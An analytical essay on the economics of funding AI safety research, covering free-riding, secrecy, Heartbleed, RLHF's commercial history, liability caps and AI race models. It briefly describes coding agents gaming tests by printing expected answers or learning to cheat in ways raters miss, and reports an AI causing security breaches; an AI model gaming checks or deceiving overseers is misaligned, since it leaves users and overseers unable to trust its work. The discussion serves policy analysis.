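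However, the fund is weak evidence that companies will do this on a large scale. Its whole budget would cover about a tenth of the cost of the $100 million method. The four founding companies shared the funding with donors including Schmidt Sciences and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Judging by their titles, none of the 11 projects was in alignment theory.

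Companies may also hesitate to cooperate because they fear that joint safety work could prompt a US antitrust investigation, according to an article in Lawfare. A compulsory scheme would avoid the free-rider problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes one, an insurance company that AI developers would own together. But the paper concedes that an insurer wouldn't fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its customers' existing products, so theoretical research would still need another source of money.

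### Secrecy as a substitute for a patent

In the example, all five developers could use the method once one of them had paid for it. But a company can keep its research secret. If secrecy works, safety knowledge is excludable, and companies might fund it for the same reason they fund other research, to get ahead of their rivals.

Some companies do behave this way. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 employees of self-driving-car companies who work with crash records. The employees regarded safety knowledge as a private source of competitive advantage, and the companies rarely share their data. The sample is small, and the advantage may be smaller in AI because passengers care about crashes more directly than a chatbot's customers care about catastrophes.

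The evidence from AI companies is mostly anecdotal. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a *Financial Times* report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that publishing there had become harder. Two senior Anthropic staff members described a much freer policy, though teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it up. The post suggests that ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most unpublished safety research.

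Suppose secrecy does work, and the method is worth $120 million to a developer that has it exclusively, because customers switch to its safer product. That developer now pays the $100 million for the research. But the other four developers go without a method that would have been worth $40 million to each of them, or $160 million in total. They may include the companies with the smallest safety teams, which need outside help most. If one of their models causes a disaster that the method would have prevented, the public loses far more than $160 million because the method was kept secret.

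Rivals might instead repeat the research, so that five companies spend $500 million to learn what one could have learned for $100 million. Selling licences would be cheaper for everyone, but knowledge is hard to sell. As Arrow explained in 1962, a buyer can't judge what an idea is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay.

Secrets also leak. According to the same post, a former technical employee at OpenAI said breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may help companies near one another. Such a secret gives its owner a head start of uncertain length and far less protection than a drug patent.

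Companies have one selfish reason to give safety methods away. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how the whole American nuclear industry suffered from the public and regulatory backlash after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. An AI developer that expects the same after a rival's accident would want its rivals to be safe. It would therefore have a reason to publish what it already knows, but it would still be tempted to let others pay for the research.

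### The best researcher and the least careful developer

Varian illustrates two ways a group's safety can depend on its members. If a city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters. If it has one wall of uneven height, attackers will come over at the lowest point. Economists call these cases "best shot" and "weakest link".

Safety knowledge is often closer to a best-shot good. If one team finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, four other teams with worse methods add little. The comparison isn't exact, because researchers build on one another's work, including failures, but it suggests that free-riding will be a serious problem. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that people underprovide a public good most in best-shot cases, less when contributions add up, and least in weakest-link cases. Harrison and Hirshleifer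 (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same ordering when people played such games.

Safety in deployment is closer to a weakest-link good, in which the overall level of safety depends most on the least careful developer. Suppose four careful developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and a fifth, careless one has a 10 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 13.5 percent. Halving the risk from each of the four careful developers lowers the total to 11.8 percent, while halving only the careless developer's risk lowers it to 8.7 percent.

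Hirshleifer's milder prediction for weakest-link cases is of limited reassurance here. When members have similar costs and benefits, each has a good reason to match the others, since a gap in its own section of the wall wastes everyone's work. But when members differ, Varian's model predicts that the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost will set the level for everybody. A developer that is short of money, or that doesn't believe in the danger, could be that member.

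Adding developers can therefore help research and harm deployment. Varian finds that if each newcomer brings its own stake and its own costs, the best ratio of benefit to cost in the group tends to rise and the worst tends to fall. (Splitting a fixed market among more companies is different, because it shrinks every stake, as with the 20 small developers above.)

The two cases call for different kinds of spending by a donor. One well-placed grant can produce a method the whole world can use, and publishing it makes safety cheaper even for a careless developer. But that developer may still decline to use it. Varian's remedy for the weakest link is a legal standard of care that makes anyone who falls below it pay damages, which requires a government.

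### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

Most of what computer security companies sell is excludable, such as a subscription to monitoring software. So although the industry grew large without needing a charity to start it, it is not a clear counterexample to the argument above.

OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts internet traffic, and anyone may read and use its code. In a 2014 essay carried by Zeus News, Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, wrote that banks, governments and makers of weapons systems relied on it. Donations came to about $2,000 a year, and all but one of its developers had another full-time job.

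Companies were willing to pay OpenSSL's developers for other things. The project charged $250 an hour for contract work and had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody had time to start. But with few exceptions, customers paid for specific results, such as a new feature, and didn't fund code review or general security work. Some of the paid work arguably did harm. Marquess thought that certifying the software for a US government standard took scarce people away from improving it.

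In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Schneier's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* recounts that Neel Mehta at Google reported it on April 1, and that the security company Codenomicon found it independently two days later. Google, which had plenty to lose and already employed a security team, resembles the developer with $150 million at stake. Its checking benefited others too, but only after the faulty code had been public for two years.

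Individuals responded first, and about 200 of them gave a total of $9,000 in about a week. IT World Canada reported that 13 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, then each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years to a new fund for shared software, a total of at least $3.9 million. The Linux Foundation (2014), which ran the fund, announced five more backers in May. The money paid for a security audit and two full-time OpenSSL developers for three years.

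Free-riding doesn't fully explain why these companies hadn't paid earlier. The 13 pledges came to $1.3 million a year, and a secure OpenSSL was probably worth more than that to several of the companies individually. The head of the Linux Foundation said the companies needed little persuading. Many of them seem never to have noticed how few people maintained the software.

The project later found a steadier income. OpenSSL (2023) reports that sponsorship varied too much from year to year for the project to hire anyone, so since 2020 it has relied mainly on selling support contracts. Companies buy them for technical help, fixes to old versions, or government certification. By August 2023, just over 70 contracts paid for eight people to work full time, while the code remained free.

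So companies can eventually pay for a public good they can't own, but in this case they started only after the Heartbleed disaster. Engineers could repair Heartbleed with a software update, whereas a serious AI accident may be harder to undo. OpenSSL also had thousands of users with practical problems and money to spend on support contracts. It is hard to see what comparable service alignment theorists could sell.

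## The case that companies will pay for safety

People who expect AI companies to fund safety work think safety is part of the product, because nobody wants to buy a model that ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files. They therefore expect safety funding to go better for AI than it did for OpenSSL, where the companies that relied on the software paid for its security only after a disaster.

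The argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Customers want models that do what they are told and cause no damage.
2. Customers can tell, at least roughly, which models those are.
3. They pay more for those models, or switch to them.
4. The work that produces such models also reduces the risk of serious harm.

If all four hold, safety work is a joint product and sales can cover much of its cost. If only the last one fails, companies will still spend a lot on work they call safety, but most of the danger will remain.

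### Learning from human feedback

The best evidence for the argument is the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique behind commercial chatbots. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, saw it as a first step towards aligning far more capable systems. He later recalled that before then, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. OpenAI was still a non-profit in 2017, so donors helped pay for this early work.

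Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a commercial product. They started with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. It was fluent but often failed to do what users asked. The researchers changed it in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
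2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings.
3. The researchers trained the language model to give answers that the second model scored highly.

They called the result InstructGPT and tested it on requests from OpenAI's customers. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time when the two models were the same size. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

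InstructGPT's final training run took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training larger models. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early blog post about the paper, recommended it even to people who cared only about capabilities.

The training also made the model worse at some standard language tests. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax, and a large loss would give companies a reason to sell the less aligned model. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in.

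But the experiment also showed limits to the safety customers were getting. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when the request asked for respectful language. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when users asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote far more of it than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's greatest limitation might be that it usually obeyed users even when that could cause harm.

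OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Some people in AI safety then accused the method's inventors of speeding up the race they had feared. One critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly because of human feedback.

Christiano disagreed in 2023. He thought training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also said somebody was bound to develop the method eventually.

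Whether the critic or Christiano was right, donors had little left to do once the early research had succeeded. If the critic was right, the method was so profitable that companies needed no grants to keep using it, and if Christiano was right, they would have adopted it or something similar anyway.

Developers have since extended the method by using AI systems to do much of the rating and by applying reinforcement learning to tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a test. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes reinforcement learning as an increasingly important source of improvements in models, and data from real use as the most valuable input. It cites an estimate that a $200 subscription buys $8,000 worth of use of Anthropic's models, and suggests that getting such data is a major reason for the subsidy. Human feedback is now one of several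 related methods that AI companies spend heavily on to make their models more capable.

### What customers want and what they can see

Most customers want a model that follows instructions, but some want it to do things that hurt other people. In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began making sexual images of real people at users' request. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that Grok produced 4.4 million images in nine days, including 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

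xAI restricted the feature after California's attorney general opened an investigation. The essay treats this as evidence that companies respond to financial and legal pressure and rarely to ethics. That seems right, but the pressure in this case came from the law. The people using the feature were getting what they had asked for.

Large customers can also push for fewer limits. The US Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any legal purpose, while Anthropic wanted tighter controls on its use for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Ouyang and colleagues mention a milder conflict, in which a business wants a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, but those people would rather be doing something else. So the claim that customers want safety holds best when the customer is also the person a failure would harm.

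Air travel meets that condition, and passengers can also see when something has gone badly wrong. In May 1996 a plane belonging to ValuJet, a low-cost American airline, crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. The news was public within hours, and investigators later published the cause. Regulators grounded the airline for about three months. When it started flying again, many passengers stayed away, which they could do without understanding aircraft maintenance. The following year ValuJet merged with a smaller airline and took that airline's name.

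Even here, customers weren't the only source of pressure, since regulators grounded the planes. But airline managers know that if they neglect safety, they risk killing their own customers in public.

Some AI failures are easy for customers to notice. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) deletes a company's customer records, the company will notice and may switch to another supplier. Rare failures are much harder to spot. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 10 million tasks, and a business gives it 100,000 tasks a year. The business has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure in a given year. If a rival's model failed ten times as often, about nine in ten businesses of that size would still see no such failure in a year.

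Customers can therefore reward a developer for fixing common mistakes, but their own experience tells them almost nothing about rare ones.

### One supplier and several client firms

Many people use AI through a business that rents a model from a developer, and they may not know which model it is. Tsoy models how these users' demand for a safe product could still influence the developer. For example, five travel agencies might use the same language model in their booking chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency pays a fine or its reputation suffers. In the basic version of Tsoy's model, the developer loses nothing.

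The decisions come in this order:

1. The developer chooses how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over a fee.
3. Each agency chooses how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost per sale is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the agency adds and n is the amount the developer used. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the developer's data are less relevant to travel bookings. With perfect training, a sale would cost a. The second term is the extra cost of mistakes. It shrinks as the data grow, and β sets how fast. Each agency adds data until the next batch would cost more than it saves.

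The agencies spend more on safety than is best for them as a group because they compete for the same customers. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can win customers from the other four. That agency gains customers, but the industry as a whole does not.

To illustrate Tsoy's formulas, suppose the agencies' holidays are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the data halves the cost of mistakes. Each agency then aims for about 53 percent more safety data than would maximise the industry's joint profit, but about 3 percent less than would maximise the combined gains of agencies and consumers. If the holidays were more alike (0.8), each agency would aim for about 9 percent more than would maximise those combined gains.

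But more competition doesn't always increase safety. It also reduces each agency's profits, and an agency that sells less gains less from making each sale safer. In Tsoy's model, the amount of safety an agency is willing to pay for falls as the number of agencies rises.

The developer invests in safety because agencies will pay a higher fee for a model that causes them less trouble. But it must bargain over the fee, so it collects only part of the benefit. If the two sides bargain equally well over a flat subscription and ρ is 0.5, the developer collects half of the gain and, according to the formulas, gathers only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry.

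This calculation assumes that the agencies would add some data of their own in either case. If so, the chatbots end up equally safe, because each agency makes up the difference. But money is wasted, because five agencies pay to gather data that the developer could have gathered once. The agencies would gain as a group by paying the developer to do more, but they don't reach that result by negotiating fees separately.

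Tsoy also finds that having several developers lowers the fees but leaves investment levels the same, at least if switching between developers is costly. Moving part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer doesn't help either, because the developer passes the cost back through higher fees.

The model is a good explanation of why firms would pay to prevent everyday errors such as bad advice or abusive language, but Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The formula assumes that mistakes become steadily rarer as the safety data grow. That is plausible for errors common enough to appear in the data, but there are no data on a failure that has never happened. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also omits the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, although an appendix adds it.

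### Safety as a business

Investors hoping for a profit could also pay for safety, by funding start-ups that sell safety tools to developers or their clients.

*ai safety needs startups*, an essay from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, argues that companies will pay for safety. It points out that most AI deployment happens outside the leading developers, where a start-up could sell monitoring or filtering. The essay compares AI to card payments. Every fraudulent payment ultimately comes out of a bank, but other firms that handle the payment can also check for fraud.

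BlueDot also thinks investors have far more money than donors. It estimates that venture capitalists invested around $190 billion in AI in 2025, and notes that one start-up, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. A company also soon learns whether anyone will buy its work, whereas a non-profit funded by grants can spend years on research that nobody uses.

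These are good reasons to start a company, but they don't show that the market will supply safety without help. BlueDot concedes that markets price safety terribly, and argues that profitable opportunities can go unused for years. Online card payments existed in the 1990s, but Stripe, which made them easy for developers to use, wasn't founded until 2010. If safety tools are similar, customers might pay for something that nobody has built yet. A donor could then do a lot of good by funding the first version.

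Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that some tools can be profitable and also make advanced AI meaningfully safer. Apollo has a stake in this argument, because the essay accompanied its change from a charitable structure into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The argument covers AI systems that could do six months of an expert's safety research, and Apollo is less confident that it extends to superintelligence.

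Others worry about how commerce changes such organisations. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* favours the commercial route but cites OpenAI, which created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. By 2024 OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, and roughly half of its safety researchers left that year. The essay also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, who feared that founders could easily rationalise each small step away from their original purpose.

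The most striking sign of demand for safety comes from interpretability, the study of why models behave as they do. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's staff struggled in the summer of 2026 to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up in which Anthropic had already invested. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about 500 times the size of the AI Safety Fund that leading developers helped to set up in 2023.

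Interpretability seems to have some commercial value, since one leading developer has invested in Goodfire and OpenAI has considered paying billions for it. But exploring a purchase costs much less than making one, and the price would have covered Goodfire's staff and expected sales as well as its research. OpenAI could also have kept the tools to itself. As with Heartbleed, the interest grew after something had gone wrong.

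Anthropic has described its own research in similar terms. In October 2026 it announced a fund for public causes, to which it plans to commit 5 percent of its shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that research on safety and interpretability stays inside the company because it has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value", which nearly matches the definition of a joint product. But the same sentence also covers biomedical research and discounts for non-profits, and it doesn't state how large the for-profit value is. The plan also needs shareholders' approval, which gives Anthropic a reason to present the research as profitable.

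It is less clear whether customers choose a developer because of its safety record. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that building AI safely "isn't a niche concern or a competitive differentiator". She probably means that every developer ought to do it, but if customers don't choose developers for their safety, the claim that they pay more for it is much weaker.

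Stratechery takes a more cynical view, that Anthropic sincerely believes in its safety policies but those policies also keep suiting its business. For example, Anthropic began keeping all customers' data from one new model for 30 days to help catch people trying to bypass the safeguards. The same data would be valuable for training, although Anthropic said it would not use it for that. A company that follows its mission when doing so is profitable will do a good deal of safety work, but there is little reason to expect it to do the safety work that isn't profitable.

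Estimates of how much companies already spend on safety depend on what counts as safety. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, an older post by the research organisation Apart, contrasted $67 billion a year of investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety. A reader objected that the larger sum must already include a lot of work on reliability, security and monitoring, and someone from Apart agreed completely. If all of that counts, companies are already by far the largest funders of safety. That would settle whether companies will pay for safety, but only if reliability work also prevents disasters.

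### Common errors and rare disasters

The commercial argument is weakest for rare, severe failures. Customers pay for behaviour they can see, so companies may make models pleasant and reliable in everyday use without fixing those failures.

Human feedback shows how this could happen. People can only reward what looks good to them, and an answer can look good and still be wrong. Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails its tests. The agent could repair the program or add a few lines that print the answers the tests expect. If customers complain about the faked answers, the developer will train the agent to stop. That training may make the agent more honest, or it may teach it to cheat in ways that raters don't notice, and complaints would fall either way.

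Christiano defended the method but said that improving it doesn't automatically count as alignment research. He wanted more work on failures too rare to show up in the training data, and on tasks where people can't easily judge the answer. Companies have an obvious reason to pay for work on hard-to-judge tasks, since customers also want correct answers to hard questions. They have less reason to pay for work on rare failures, because hardly any customers will see one.

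The reply is that hidden misbehaviour also ruins a product, especially an agent sold to businesses. A firm buys an agent so that its staff don't have to watch every step. If an employee finds that the agent has faked one set of test results, the firm has to recheck all the agent's other work and loses most of the savings. Deception therefore makes an agent nearly worthless to its owner, even though a chatbot can flatter its users and still be popular. This gives developers of agents a commercial reason to care about how their models behave when unmonitored. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire fits this argument well, because after the breaches it needed to understand behaviour that its own staff couldn't explain.

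Customers would notice a faster or cheaper model sooner than a more reliable one, but many more people have already worked on speed and cost, so a developer's next $10 million may go further on reliability. That is particularly likely for a smaller company that can't afford the largest training runs and has to compete on something else.

The strength of the reply depends on whether everyday cheating and catastrophic failure have the same cause. If both come from a general tendency to deceive, a developer that removes this tendency because its business customers object to it also makes everyone else safer. But if a model behaves well in ordinary work and fails only in situations that have never come up before, no customer will complain until it is too late.

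Some people who did commercially useful safety work drew a similar line. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that improving current systems did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones. Apollo has much the same doubts about superintelligence. Ralston, an investor, makes the same exception for the gravest dangers, among which he counts permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance.

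The fourth claim is partly true. Commercial pressure should reduce deception that happens often enough for business customers to catch it. Other failures would appear only in much more capable systems. Commercial pressure gives companies a reason to address those only if they expect to sell such systems and start work before the first accident.

### People who are not born yet

Even if all four claims were true, the market would not reflect the interests of people who can't be customers. Someone born in 2080 may have to live with the results of an AI company's mistake in 2030, but can't buy a safer model or stop using a dangerous one. Future people are the closest match in AI safety to patients who can't pay for drugs, though they can't offer even the $3 for a course of treatment that the patients in the earlier example could.

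If a disaster would kill everyone, precautions that save today's customers also save their descendants. This is why Jones could argue for heavy spending without counting future generations. Protecting today's customers does the least for future people when harms build up slowly or arrive late, such as a surveillance state that can't be removed.

Suppose a precaution against a harm of that kind costs $300 million and is worth $200 million to people alive today and $5 billion to people born later. No company would pay for it, even with better tests, a patent, and the ability to charge every living person exactly what the precaution is worth to them.

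Donors can pay on behalf of people who aren't born yet, as they do for patients with sleeping sickness, but bad grants are much harder to notice and correct when the beneficiaries live in the future. Gavi can count how many children got the pneumococcal vaccine and see whether fewer of them died. A donor who tries to protect people in 2080 will probably never find out whether it worked. Unlike donors and companies, governments can also borrow the money now and have later taxpayers repay it, which makes future people pay without their consent.

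## The case that companies will pay too little

An AI company can also harm people alive today without losing a sale. If a terrorist uses a model to design a virus, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the model's developer. They can't pressure the company beforehand by refusing to buy, and it may not have enough money to compensate them afterwards. A developer that tried to protect them by testing for longer could also lose customers to a faster rival.

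### Harm to people outside the sale

Askell and colleagues accept that customers, lawsuits and the threat of tighter regulation give companies reasons to make their products safe. Bystanders have much less influence over companies. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars because of a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars.

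Brakes are an easy case, though, because the driver wants them to work as much as the pedestrian does. In some uses of AI, the customer's interests differ from those of the people affected. Courts, for example, use software to assess how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. If the software is biased, the defendant suffers, and the court that chose it may not notice. Making the software fairer would protect defendants rather than the customer, so the developer is unlikely to recover the expense through sales.

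Some harm is also hard to attribute to anyone. Fakes from many AI systems may make people trust online information less, and no single company would be responsible. Bengio and colleagues expect companies to invest less in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Even when the victim is obvious, the fault may lie with the company that trained the model, the company that built an app on it, or the user.

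Most of this argument is theoretical. The previous edition of the same report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and relied on economic principles and evidence from other industries. It also noted that a company that releases a risky model may lose its users' trust. It is fairly clear that companies will spend too little on safety, but the size of the shortfall is a guess.

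Companies don't care only about profit. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case, because the people who run and staff AI companies care what their products do. But acting on that concern costs money. Microsoft warned that facial recognition could help suppress political speech and asked for regulation that would require companies to invest in safeguards. Without such a law, a company that adds safeguards pays for something its competitors can skip.

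### A company can lose only what it owns

In Tsoy's model, an AI supplier may underinvest in safety because its business clients don't pay it the full value of that work. A company may also underinvest because a disaster can cost far more than the company is worth.

Suppose an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening and would cost the world $1 trillion. The company responsible is worth $200 billion, so that is the most it can lose, whatever a court orders it to pay. A $2 billion safety measure would cut the chance of the accident to 0.5 percent. That reduction is worth $5 billion to society (0.5 percent of $1 trillion) but only $1 billion to the company (0.5 percent of $200 billion), so the company doesn't buy it, even though society would gain more than the measure costs.

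The gap grows with the size of the disaster:

| Cost of the accident | Value of the measure to society | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | $1 billion |

The company gains nothing by preventing damage beyond the first $200 billion. In a footnote, Askell and colleagues say they expect companies to give too little weight to catastrophes if their losses are capped at what they can pay. Making the company legally liable for all the damage wouldn't solve this by itself, because the company couldn't pay for it all, but compulsory insurance might.

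By this reasoning, richer companies have more incentive to pay for safety. The company in the example would buy the measure if it were worth more than $400 billion, while a start-up worth $5 billion would pay no more than $25 million for it. A company that might go bankrupt anyway has even less to lose. A 50 percent chance of failing commercially before any accident could happen halves its expected loss from the accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI start-ups are probably under pressure to survive despite their high valuations, and that this pressure pushes the care they take to prevent rare disasters further below the efficient level.

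The cap doesn't affect smaller accidents, and a company may even be too careful about those. A chatbot scandal that does $1 billion of damage could easily reduce the developer's value by $20 billion if customers lose confidence. A developer can therefore spend heavily on preventing embarrassing failures and still neglect the ones that would bankrupt it.

### The cost of a late release

Suppose engineers find a cheaper version of the measure, costing $500 million. It is worth $1 billion to the company, so the company would now buy it if that were the only cost. But the extra testing would also delay the next model by three months, costing the company $3 billion in profit. Rivals that released first would gain $2.8 billion of that, and nobody would gain the other $200 million. The total cost of $3.5 billion exceeds the $1 billion benefit, so the company releases the model without the tests.

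The delay costs society much less than it costs the company, because rivals gain most of what the company loses. The total cost is about $700 million plus whatever customers lose by waiting, and the benefit is $5 billion. If all the developers waited three months, none would lose customers to the others. Each would pay $700 million for a measure worth $1 billion to it, so each would still gain. But any one of them could gain more by releasing early while the others waited.

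Drug companies also profit from launching early, since their patents are already running, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure together make safety failures too expensive to risk. A company that runs its trials also doesn't have to worry about a rival skipping them, because regulators wouldn't let the rival sell its drug.

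Being first in AI may not be worth so much. Askell and colleagues point out that a follower can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that late entrants do better in many markets. If the delay in the example cost $400 million instead of $3 billion, the company would run the tests.

### Models of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which depends on factors such as talent and money, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety.

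A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

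s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still keeps the follower behind. That level is its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or full safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70 percent when enmity is 1, 40 percent when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 0.3 or below.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formula gives an average risk of 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. The danger is smaller when skill matters more than risk-taking, because leads are larger.

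The teams would do better if they could all promise to be safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to calculate a team's average payoff before anyone knows who is ahead. With two teams and an enmity of 1, this payoff is half the average level of safety. It is about 0.17 in the race and 0.5 if both teams are fully safe, so even bitter rivals would triple their payoff.

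Other assumptions can make developers more careful. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that skips precautions moves faster but risks a setback that hurts only itself. If two equal developers would otherwise split a prize, and one can take all of it by skipping precautions, doing so raises its expected winnings only if its chance of a setback is below 50 percent, ignoring the cost of precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that the public finds out and refuses to use the product. A careless team that works twice as fast as its rival takes two-thirds of the market instead of half, but a 25 percent chance of exposure cancels that advantage. Self-interest works well in these models because careful developers escape the consequences of a rival's carelessness, which they wouldn't in a catastrophe that hits everyone.

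The models also differ on secrecy. *Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another. But in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan summarises, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Endless racing is also possible in that model only when the risk of disaster is low.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence from real people, who played a race game in which the unsafe option was faster. Players who were behind chose it more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. We can't infer from a game like this how a board of directors would behave, but the result fits the idea that a developer losing ground is the one to worry about.

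In Gan's own model of the race, three equal developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a "takeoff". The takeoff runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. A catastrophe at any of the developers wipes out all three. When they race, they spend half of their computing power on capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6 percent. The rule ignores everyone else's losses, so the developers would choose it for purely selfish reasons if they could bind one another.

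If one developer adopts the slow pace alone, the others slow down only partly and the risk falls to 57 percent. This achieves only 27 percent of the improvement under the common rule. When Gan makes safety research more productive in the model, the developers use part of the extra safety to go faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. If the model is right, a donor who pays for such research can expect to lose a similar share of the benefit.

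These results depend heavily on the inputs. The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, and sets the advantage of being early at whatever level produces that result. The model is therefore not evidence of how large that advantage is.

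Gilson (2026) quotes Jones calling the AI labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", meaning that each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this picture of the race to artificial general intelligence. It argues that racing endangers the racer too, that the rewards of winning may be smaller than they look, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer might prefer to go slowly as long as its rivals did too, and an agreement to go slowly would be much easier to keep.

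### How much would be worth spending

The $1 trillion example uses invented numbers. Jones tries to estimate how much a whole society should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, counting only people alive today. Jones drew on the example of Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of people.

In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption c and safety spending x. After ten years, a one-time extinction risk δ(x) either happens or doesn't. The person chooses x to maximise

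u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, V is the value of the rest of life, and β discounts V because it comes later. Safety spending should rise until one more dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra chance of survival that the dollar would buy.

In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk if nobody spends anything. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values the rest of an average American's life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

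Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending did too little to reduce it.

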